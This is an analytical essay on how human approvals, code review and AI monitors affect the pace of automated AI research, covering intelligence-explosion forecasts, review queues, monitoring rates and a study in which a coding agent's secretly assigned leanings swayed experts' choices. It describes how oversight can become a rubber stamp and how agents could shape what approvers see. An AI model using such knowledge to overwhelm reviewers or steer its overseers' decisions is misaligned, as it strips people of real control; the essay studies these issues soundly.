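Computing power ("compute") matters even more if some of the work takes a fixed time on the chips. Suppose that 60 of the 180 days are a training run that agents can't shorten because its length depends on the hardware. Approvals still take 3.6 days, which leaves 116.4 days of work for agents to speed up. If they did all of it instantly, the cycle would take 63.6 days, a speedup of 2.8. Without approvals it would take 60 days, a speedup of 3. Removing the approvals would therefore increase the pace by at most 6%, whereas in the earlier example it tripled the pace.

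Longer approvals would still slow research. With 18 days of approvals, the greatest possible speedup is 2.3, and abolishing them would gain up to 30%. But people can also do much of the approval work during a long training run, for instance by reading the safety tests on earlier versions of the model.

Sixty days is a reasonable assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts current training runs at up to three months or more. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. A company short of chips may therefore have to wait for experiments throughout the cycle, as well as for the final training run near its end.

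If compute limits research this tightly, approvals that take a few days hardly matter, but otherwise they could become the slowest part of the process. How much keeping people in charge slows research therefore depends on an argument, begun for other reasons, about whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips.

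### The dispute over compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by a research organisation that expects such an explosion to be possible, sets out the sceptics' case with a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute, *L* is the amount of thinking that AI systems put into research, and *α* is roughly the share of the work that depends on compute. The number *ρ* measures how well thinking can replace compute. If *ρ* is zero or above, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below zero, the pace of progress has a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs. Setting *ρ* to −1 and *K* to 1 gives Amdahl's law, with *α* in place of *f* and *L* in place of *s*.

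With *α* at one half, the ceiling is 2 to the power of −1/*ρ*. Economists' estimates of *ρ* for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed. The sceptics at Epoch AI, whom Forethought answers, used a figure of about −0.4 from American manufacturing, which puts it near 6. If they are right, approvals of 2% would never slow research much. Even if agents did their share of the work instantly, a ceiling of 6 would leave a cycle of 30 days, and removing the 3.6 days spent on approvals would increase speed by less than 14%.

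Forethought doubts that the manufacturing figure applies to AI research. Economists measured it while the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many powers of ten. The figures also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, researchers need experiments more than they need chips, and the same chips can run twice as many experiments when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient.

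For a decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed down. This is Forethought's best argument, made in reply to the objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that their number doesn't grow when the models grow too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* adds that the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight powers of ten in thirteen years, against perhaps three or four for human labour. The commenter argues that people who had only an abacus could have used the same formula to conclude, wrongly, that modern chips would speed up AI research about fourfold.

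However, all that past progress happened while compute was growing, and it is hard to tell how much of it the extra compute made possible. Some of the best algorithms work well only at large scale. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example. It also discusses what this would mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets, who might test the next such idea on a small model and discard it.

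Attempts to measure the effect don't settle much. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that an intelligence explosion requires compute and research labour to be good substitutes for each other. Chan and colleagues say that Whitfill and Wu's evidence counts against an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for compute cuts the estimated returns to research effort to about a third, below the level at which progress would feed on itself. They propose testing the question directly, for example by giving research teams randomly sized compute budgets.

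In 2025, Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute limits at 10–40%. It defined one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Approvals would begin to matter long before progress became that fast.

Even with plenty of chips, limits on dividing up the work might slow agents down. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models leave out how far people or agents can divide research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before looking for the next.

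According to Trammell, AI research has two limits of this sort. Experiments have "serial depth", meaning many of their computations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single one. Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Tools such as agent teams raise the number of agents that can usefully work together, but that number is finite at any moment.

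The outcome of full automation then depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing population of agents, the usual forecasts of a technological explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than that population but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still comes, but later. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks automation will still probably produce an explosion, but points out that hardly anyone has studied the number that determines which case applies. Researchers could measure it by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

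A limit on parallel work has much the same effect as a long training run. It keeps *s* low, and so reduces the gain from abolishing approvals. But better coordination and faster chips can relax the limit without speeding up approvals.

Training runs may not stay long either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a hypothetical two-month run and a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency. The company could use a factor of three to finish sooner and a factor of ten to train a larger model. In the example above, the 60-day run would then take 20 days, and removing the 3.6 days of approvals would gain up to 18% instead of 6%. After another such improvement, the run would take under seven days and the gain would be 54%. After a third, it would be about 160%. Long training runs can therefore keep the proportional slowdown from approvals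 small for years, but it can then grow quite quickly as runs get shorter.

### Deliberate delay in the forecasts

Most forecasts of automated research estimate what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed it down. That is a reasonable way to study the technology, but readers can easily mistake the result for a prediction of what will happen. Forethought says explicitly that its analysis describes companies pursuing their short-term interests while "social factors don't slow down the pace of AI progress". In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

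Short approvals are compatible with both outcomes. If progress is proportional to the number of research cycles, approvals that take 2% of the original cycle time allow up to fifty years of progress in one year. Approvals that take 10% would limit progress to ten years in one, ruling out the more extreme outcome for as long as they remained in place.

A simple model in the same Forethought paper shows how approvals would affect the explosion itself. AI systems write papers that make the systems more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. In one version, the first doubling of efficiency takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though the paper acknowledges that physical limits would intervene. If every doubling also needs a 3.6-day approval, then by the eleventh doubling the research takes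 less time than the approval, and no later doubling can take less than 3.6 days. In this model, the length of the approval ends up setting the speed of AI progress. A 3.6-day approval turns the explosion into steady exponential growth of about a hundred doublings a year, which is still very fast. A month-long approval would hold progress to at most twelve doublings a year.

Forethought suggests that governments might aim for steady growth in AI capabilities. It also imagines a messier version, in which people put up barriers when progress feels too fast and take them down when it feels too slow, as many countries did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Because repealing an approval causes such a large jump in speed, progress could accelerate abruptly when the barriers come down. As a remedy, the paper proposes outside sign-off on high-stakes decisions, including those about rapid advances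 in AI, but its forecast doesn't include such approvals.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, also leave steps that people keep by choice off their list of what could hold back an explosion. The four items on the list are diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. Steps kept by choice come up under policy, where they suggest that governments consider limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period.

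In economists' models, the human share of research also tends to shrink as AI improves. In Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), every 1% rise in the level of technology reduces by a fixed percentage the share of tasks that only people can do. In simulations based on recent trends, an intelligence explosion occurs 49% of the time. It requires AI both to take over more tasks and to become more efficient at those it already does. Reserving a set of tasks for people would keep the human share from falling below a minimum, so the 49% figure applies only if no tasks are reserved. Cunningham and colleagues, however, distinguish between research that can be automated and research that is, because regulation or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. They warn that politics could slow deployment substantially even after the technical conditions for an explosion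 are met.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", which differ in whether development is deliberately delayed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this they mean, roughly, a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

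Routine approvals probably don't count as a substantial slowdown, and leaving them out hardly affects the forecast date for the superhuman researcher. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. At that speed, abolishing approvals that once took 2% of the cycle would add about 3.5% to the pace. Several of their methods also extend recent trends, which already include the delay because companies were approving their training runs while those trends developed. The trends don't include the growth in the delay's share of the cycle, and this omission matters much more for forecasts of what happens after the superhuman researcher arrives. The forecast's condition of no substantial slowdown is mainly about pauses, and the forecasters hope it will fail, since they call for the whole industry to pause or slow down substantially.

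The best-known use of Amdahl's law against these forecasts is *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, by the software engineer Steve Newman. In the discussion that followed, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI became vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but offered little help with the last ten, research could go at most a hundred times faster, because those ten make up at least 1% of the work. According to a reader's defence of the AI 2027 scenario beneath Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, superhuman AI researchers in its supporting analysis speed up research about 25 times, and a later, more capable generation speeds it up about 250 times, which is above Newman's limit.

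Newman's critics replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as people at all of the activities, including the last ten. Even if it were no better at those, it could do them thirty times faster by thinking thirty times faster. One of the scenario's authors agreed and said that the analysis already accounted for bottlenecks. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman conceded that he had misread what "superhuman AI researcher" meant. He still found the very high speedups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

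The critics had the stronger argument in that exchange, because Newman was talking about things AI can't do, and the scenario assumes it can do them. But their reply doesn't work for a step reserved for humans, because an AI system that thinks thirty times faster than the chief scientist doesn't get her signature any sooner. For research to go 25 times as fast, all the approvals in a 180-day cycle would have to fit into 7.2 days, even if everything else took no time, and for it to go 250 times as fast, into about 17 hours.

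Interconnects, an AI newsletter, made a related argument. Its case against the scenario is mostly that AI research is messy and compute is getting more expensive, and its prediction that there would be no obvious acceleration now looks wrong. But it also argued that companies so short of chips were unlikely to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of them. This is a forecast about what companies will permit, so better models don't refute it.

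## Review that grows with the amount of AI work

Requiring a person to read every code change differs from requiring one approval per cycle, because faster agents write more changes, and ten times as many changes means ten times as much to read. Batching doesn't save time, because reading twenty changes together takes about as long as reading them one at a time.

Such a check therefore limits output directly. Suppose a team merged ten changes a day before it had agents, and its only reviewer can review twenty a day. As long as the reviewer must approve every change, the team can merge at most twice as many changes a day as before, however fast its agents are.

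### How a review queue builds up

Delays begin well before the reviewer reaches that limit. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one reviewer who takes changes in order. Changes arrive at random moments, and the length of each review also varies at random (both follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can handle *μ* changes a day and *λ* arrive, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

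$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

A reviewer with capacity for 20 changes a day spends 24 minutes on the average change, assuming an eight-hour day.

| Changes arriving per day | Share of the day the reviewer is busy | Average wait, including the review | Average number of changes in the queue or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 days | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 days | 9 |
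| 19 | 95% | 1 day | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 days | 99 |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without end | Grows without end |

The waits grow because the reviewer can't use quiet hours to read changes that haven't arrived yet. When several changes arrive close together, they create a backlog, and a reviewer whose day is nearly full has little time to clear it. If better agents raised the team's output by a fifth, from 16 changes a day to 19.2, the average wait would become five times as long.

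When more than 20 changes arrive a day, the wait has no stable average because the backlog keeps growing. At 22 a day, the backlog grows by about two changes a day, so after a hundred working days a new change has about 200 others ahead of it and waits ten days. At 40 a day, the queue reaches that length in ten days.

A second reviewer would double the review capacity. Sharing a queue also helps a little, since each change waits about half a day when two reviewers share 38 changes a day, compared with a full day when one reviewer receives 19. But the company would have to keep adding reviewers in proportion to its agents' output, and it can start more agents much faster than it can train people to review their work.

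Real waits can be longer or shorter than in the model. Agents that finish their work in bursts make waits longer, while engineers who see a long queue may shorten them by holding back less important changes. Reviewers under pressure may also skim, which shortens the queue but makes their judgment worse. Backlogs rarely grow forever, because at some point the company slows its agents, adds reviewers or checks less.

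### Code review at AI companies

Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's eightfold rise in code per engineer may overstate productivity, but reviewers have to read the extra lines whether or not they are useful. The volume has kept rising. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, October 2026) reported a fivefold increase in software engineers' code commits (saved sets of changes) over six months.

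Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once AI-written code is as good as theirs, and to review it instead. If they review more slowly than Claude writes, their reviewing will limit the pace of AI development. The company has a similar problem outside engineering, where its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue, and somebody has to choose among them.

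Some evidence suggests that people are already reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and finds that the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. Code from automated accounts gets far fewer comments per line still. Comments are an imperfect measure, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may not leave one. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing the will to take real ownership of model-driven work. This is one insider's view, but it is consistent with the comment data.

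### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* offers a general model of human effort that grows with the amount of work. It treats a task as *E* small decisions, of which a fraction *ν* are "novel", meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People specify those decisions, verify the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into pieces that it can handle. Their total effort is

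$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)E$$

where the three *c* terms are the effort per decision that goes into verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. Better agents shrink the numbers in the brackets, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. That stops being true only if all four numbers fall to zero.

The paper describes this result as little more than bookkeeping. The result follows from five assumptions, and the paper discusses what would happen if each one failed.

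| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One high-level instruction can settle many later decisions, so people have less to specify |
| Every decision is either novel or routine | Agents guess some novel decisions correctly, which lowers human effort but keeps it proportional to the task |
| Verifying takes effort in proportion to output | Automated tests or formal proofs can check the work at little human cost |
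| People know in advance what they want | In exploratory work, they must also react to results, which adds effort (an agent with goals of its own would need no instructions, but the model doesn't cover that case) |
| Agents don't learn during a task | The agent needs fewer and fewer instructions, so specifying grows much more slowly than the task |

The paper identifies learning during a task as the most likely way for the model to be wrong, but for reserved steps the assumption about verification matters most. In the model, *c<sub>v</sub>* depends on how far a person trusts the agent, so a good record should lower it. A policy that someone must read every change stops *c<sub>v</sub>* from falling, however good the record is. Even if agents understood every request and never made a mistake, human effort would still be *c<sub>v</sub>E*.

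The paper's simulations cover tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with fifty runs for each combination of task size and agent. Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort, and correcting an error takes two. When 30% of decisions are novel, an ordinary agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision on the longest task. A much better agent, which makes fewer errors and catches 80% of its errors itself, needs 0.36. For both agents, effort grows almost exactly in proportion to task length.

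Readers can calculate the 0.36 by hand by adding 0.3 for specifying, 0.02 for verifying and about 0.04 for correcting the remaining errors. The simulations confirm the algebra and show the savings that better agents could bring for particular parameter values. They can't show that real work contains a constant share of novel decisions, or that people must check a constant share of the output, because both are inputs.

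Another of its simulations varies how much of the person's intention the agent can infer. Human effort falls from 1.05 units per decision when the agent can infer none of it to 0.06 when it can infer 99%, and 0.05 of that remainder is verification. As agents get better at working out what people want, checking makes up a larger share of the remaining human effort.

How often people need to check also depends on the error rate. Suppose a person wants at least an 80% chance that no step has gone wrong since the last check. Under the paper's formula, they must check every 4 steps if each step succeeds 95% of the time, every 22 at 99%, and every 223 at 99.9%. The paper's emphasis on proportional growth makes it easy to miss that agents that make a tenth as many errors can do about ten times as much work for the same number of checks.

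### Idle agents and lost progress

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the figure covers interactive sessions, in which an employee works with Claude directly, and the study combined personnel records, agent logs, calendars and Slack messages with interviews of 17 employees.

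A session that is active only 20% of the time would finish in a fifth of the time if people always answered immediately, but employees can run several sessions at once. With five such sessions, a person keeps the equivalent of one agent working continuously, and with fifteen, the equivalent of three. Waiting also wastes little computing capacity, because a paused session leaves the chips free to run somebody else's model. When human attention is scarce and agents are plentiful, a company should expect its agents to spend a lot of time idle.

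"Waiting for human input" also covers more than waiting for approval. An agent may have asked its user to clarify a request, or it may have finished its job and be waiting for another. Some of the waiting may happen during lunch breaks and overnight. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

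Agents can spend most of their time waiting even when no human has to approve their work. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed one night in which Claude agents built eleven features of an iPhone app, one after another, while another Claude session approved the plans and merged the code. The job took 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. The rest included tests, builds and checks in a simulated phone. An infinitely fast model would therefore have made the night's work only 1.35 times as fast. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. This is a single developer's experiment, and Blahunka expects that about a tenth of the time is misclassified.

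Other findings in the Anthropic study are better evidence that human attention is running out. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to track them, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the extra meetings come from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

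Agents' total working hours first exceeded employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August, doubling roughly every two months. If output kept doubling at that rate, reading all of it would go from taking half the working week to taking the whole week in another two months. Output may well grow more slowly than hours, however. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, points out that three agents working for an hour count as three hours, so six times the hours doesn't mean six times the output. The same report mentions an engineer who has an AI assistant screen requests from other AI agents. Companies do the same on a much larger scale.

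### AI reviewers before human ones

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. If a person still approves every change, the automated check can make each human review shorter, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviews. In the queue example, cutting the average review from 24 minutes to 18 would raise the reviewer's capacity to almost 27 changes a day. With 19 arrivals a day, the average wait would fall from a day to about an hour. The queue would become overloaded again once the agents produced 27 changes a day. To remove the limit, the company has to let some changes merge with only the AI reviewer's approval.

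Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so the result is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. It is only a weak reason to remove the human one, because a test on bugs that got past those checks can't show how many bugs the AI reviewer would miss that people now catch.

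A company can also use more than one AI reviewer. In Blahunka's experiment, a new Claude agent and OpenAI's GPT checked each feature at the same time, which reduces the risk of shared errors and adds little delay.

### Approval only for risky actions

Another approach is to let agents take routine actions freely and stop them only before risky ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company does this with a real-time monitor that checks agents' actions before they take effect, according to a summary in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August 2026, the monitor handled more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

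People could not have done that job. If approving a decision took ten seconds, a billion of them would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for some 17,000 people. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees. There are far fewer blocked decisions, around 700 a day, so seven people working full-time every day could spend five minutes on each.

In exchange, the company gives up human review of everything it classes as routine, so a great deal depends on what it puts in that class. According to Pistillo and colleagues, users can change which categories of action the monitors block and what exceptions they allow. The companies also warn that such tools don't guarantee security.

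Individual users make a similar trade. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude's coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they were still paying attention. They had switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent, so it kept working unless somebody stopped it.

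At Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But if the number of sessions grew by more than about 64% over the same months, employees still intervened more often in total.

### Reading a sample

A company can also let most work through and have people read only some of it. Most human safety review of agents now works this way, after AI monitors have done the first pass. Anthropic's figures show how steep the filtering is:

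| Stage of Anthropic's review | Transcripts per week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' work | 50–100 million, judging by the flag rate | 100% |
| AI monitors flag as possibly harmful | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| People read | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

People therefore read about one flag in 2,000, and one transcript in every one to two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 account that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 transcripts from OpenAI's internal coding agents went to review. OpenAI's higher share doesn't show that it was more careful, because the figures are months apart and the companies may divide agents' work into transcripts differently. Both companies' figures also count only dedicated safety review, so they leave out any work read by the engineers who assigned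 the tasks.

If people review a random sample of the agents' code changes, their work doesn't have to grow with the number of changes. When 300 randomly chosen changes contain no serious flaw, reviewers can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the changes have one. A sample of 300 is enough whether the agents wrote ten thousand changes or a million, contrary to the assumption in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that people must inspect a constant fraction of the output.

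However, while the company can use a fixed sample to track the error rate as output grows, this doesn't keep the number of errors steady. An error rate of 1% means 100 flawed changes in ten thousand, but 10,000 in a million. To have the same confidence that a million changes contained no more than 100 flawed ones, the company would have to read about 30,000 changes without finding a flawed one.

The fifty transcripts that Anthropic's staff read are the ones its monitors rank highest. For finding rare, serious problems, this is clearly better than a random sample. If one transcript in a million contained something serious, Anthropic's agents would produce at least fifty such transcripts a week, but a weekly random sample of fifty would include one only about once every four centuries. However, the top fifty can't be used to estimate how common problems are in the remaining transcripts, so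 a company that also wants to know this needs a random sample as well.

*Comprehension Audits* proposes requiring a sign-off on the sampled work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible for it without letting them consult an AI. If they couldn't explain it, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything. Most work would proceed without delay, but every team would know it might be audited. No frontier company is known to have adopted the idea.

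### Checking after the fact

Reviewing work after it is done does not delay the agents. The company accepts that some harmful work will go ahead, and relies on noticing and undoing it quickly. This suits code that engineers can easily withdraw, but not irreversible steps such as releasing a model's weights.

The delay before somebody acts then matters as much as the share of work people read. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. At Anthropic, an ordinary review can come up to a week after the work. In a week, an agent that works day and night at ten times a person's speed can do about 1,700 hours of human work, which is most of a working year.

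Anthropic seems to be moving further in this direction. *Comprehension Audits* cites Boris Cherny's scheme of steps in AI adoption. Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, places Anthropic at the third step, where people manage by exception, and says it is pushing towards the fourth. At that step, Claude starts most of the agents, and people set the overall aims and look into exceptions.

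### A backlog of 5,000 flags

Pistillo and colleagues show how an incident could overwhelm human reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people could process only about 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. Meanwhile, the agents might keep acting and cause more flags.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- A person has to read every one of the 5,000 flags.
- Reviewers can't work faster than they do in an ordinary week.
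- They set aside their usual fifty transcripts, since otherwise they would never get to the backlog.
- No new flags arrive.
- Each flag needs its own review, even if hundreds have the same cause.

The assumption about speed is the weakest. Anthropic chooses to pass fifty transcripts a week to people, and nothing suggests that this is the most they could read. If each flag took 20 minutes to review, the backlog would take about 1,700 hours, which 42 people could finish in a week. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, though they doubt this would be enough in a severe incident.

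The size of the surge is also unremarkable. Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags in a normal week, and if people read 50 a week, they would need 38 years to read one week's flags. The company avoids this backlog by having AI systems decide which flags people see. An incident would therefore strain human review only if it produced far more flags that AI systems couldn't be trusted to sort. The example is a good reason to have extra reviewers on call, though it is a poor guide to how long a company would take to respond.

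### Review restored after outages

Companies add human checks as well as remove them. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon disputed how far AI was to blame for the outages. As reported, the rule is a true sign-off, because each change must wait for the senior engineer's approval.

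A rule of this kind takes more of senior engineers' time as people use AI more. If AI helps with one change in ten, senior engineers have a modest amount of extra reading. If it helps with nine in ten, the rule covers nearly everything their junior colleagues produce, and all of that work has to wait for a senior engineer's review. A company in that position would probably have to narrow the rule to its riskiest systems or let AI reviewers handle part of the load.

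Companies are also unusually likely to restore a dropped check after an outage, because customers notice within minutes, the company can estimate the cost, and engineers can often trace the failure to a particular change. A flaw in how a company trained or tested a model might stay hidden for months, so managers who had dropped a check on that work would have no similar event to prompt them to restore it.

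## Whether the person who approves still decides

A reviewer with too much to read can always clear the queue by approving changes without reading them. Every change still has a person's name on it, but review no longer causes a delay. An executive can rubber-stamp a go/no-go decision in the same way. A company's written policy doesn't show whether its approvers are rubber-stamping.

### Formal and real authority

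In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can choose one of several projects or do nothing. At least one project would be terrible for both of them, and they can't tell which without investigating, so neither picks at random. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder.

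The superior has the formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests match. She accepts, because *αB* is better than nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff, with *c*(*E*) as the cost of her effort, is

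$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - c(E)$$

The subordinate's proposal passes unchanged with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and this is his real authority.

| Superior informed (*E*) | Subordinate informed (*e*) | Superior chooses | Proposal passes unchanged | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |

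The superior also has less reason to investigate as her subordinate improves. Her gain from a small increase in *E* is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*. If *α* is 0.9, raising *e* from 50% to 95% cuts this from 0.55*B* to about 0.15*B*. Reading less is then a sensible use of her time. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common in AI companies.

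Suppose agents propose a training run and write the documents supporting it. They have processed every log, so *e* is close to 1. The chief scientist has one afternoon to review the proposal and can read only a small part of what they produced. The model predicts that she will approve nearly everything unchanged.

The person who approves is in a weaker position than the superior in the model, who investigates separately from the subordinate. If agents write the cost forecast, choose which test results go into it and answer her questions, she can read every page and still know only what they selected.

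The superior in the model also knows *α*, but the chief scientist has to guess it. Suppose 99 of every 100 proposals are each worth 1 to the company and the other costs it 50. The average proposal is worth 0.49, so an approver who can't tell them apart does best by approving them all, including the one that approval is meant to stop.

Aghion and Tirole argue that superiors have a reason to hold back, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. That matters for human staff, but it's hard to see why it would apply to an agent that investigates because its instructions require it.

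Approval rates don't show who really decides. An executive who approves 98% of proposals may be signing blindly, or the agents may have learned what she rejects and stopped proposing it. Outside assessments have the same limitation. *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents' judgment, cites an assessment of four frontier companies in which the evaluation group METR found no sign that any company left its research agenda or budget to agents. That is good evidence about formal authority, but agents could have shaped many of those decisions through the material people read before making them.

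Code review can continue as a formal step while reviewers give each line less attention. In the open-source AI projects that *Comprehension Audits* examines, about 80% of changes without detected AI use received a formal human review in mid-2026, the same share as in early 2024. Over that period, reviewers' comments per line, a rough measure of attention, fell to 46% of their earlier rate. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before, spread over far more lines.

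### The 86% study

The most direct experiment on this question is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published on 27 October 2026. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

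The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

- measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms by adjusting for their differences or by tracking how each group changed over time
- assessing all member farms or only enrolled ones
- weighting farms by production or equally
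- expanding the programme or ending it

A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour on each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The study compared participants whose agents had drawn opposite options. If the agent had no influence, people would side with it 50% of the time.

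On the four analytical decisions, participants sided with their agent 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study.

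The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, moving people by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A company that reserves the go/no-go decision for people but lets agents choose the measures and methods may therefore be reserving the step with the least left to decide.

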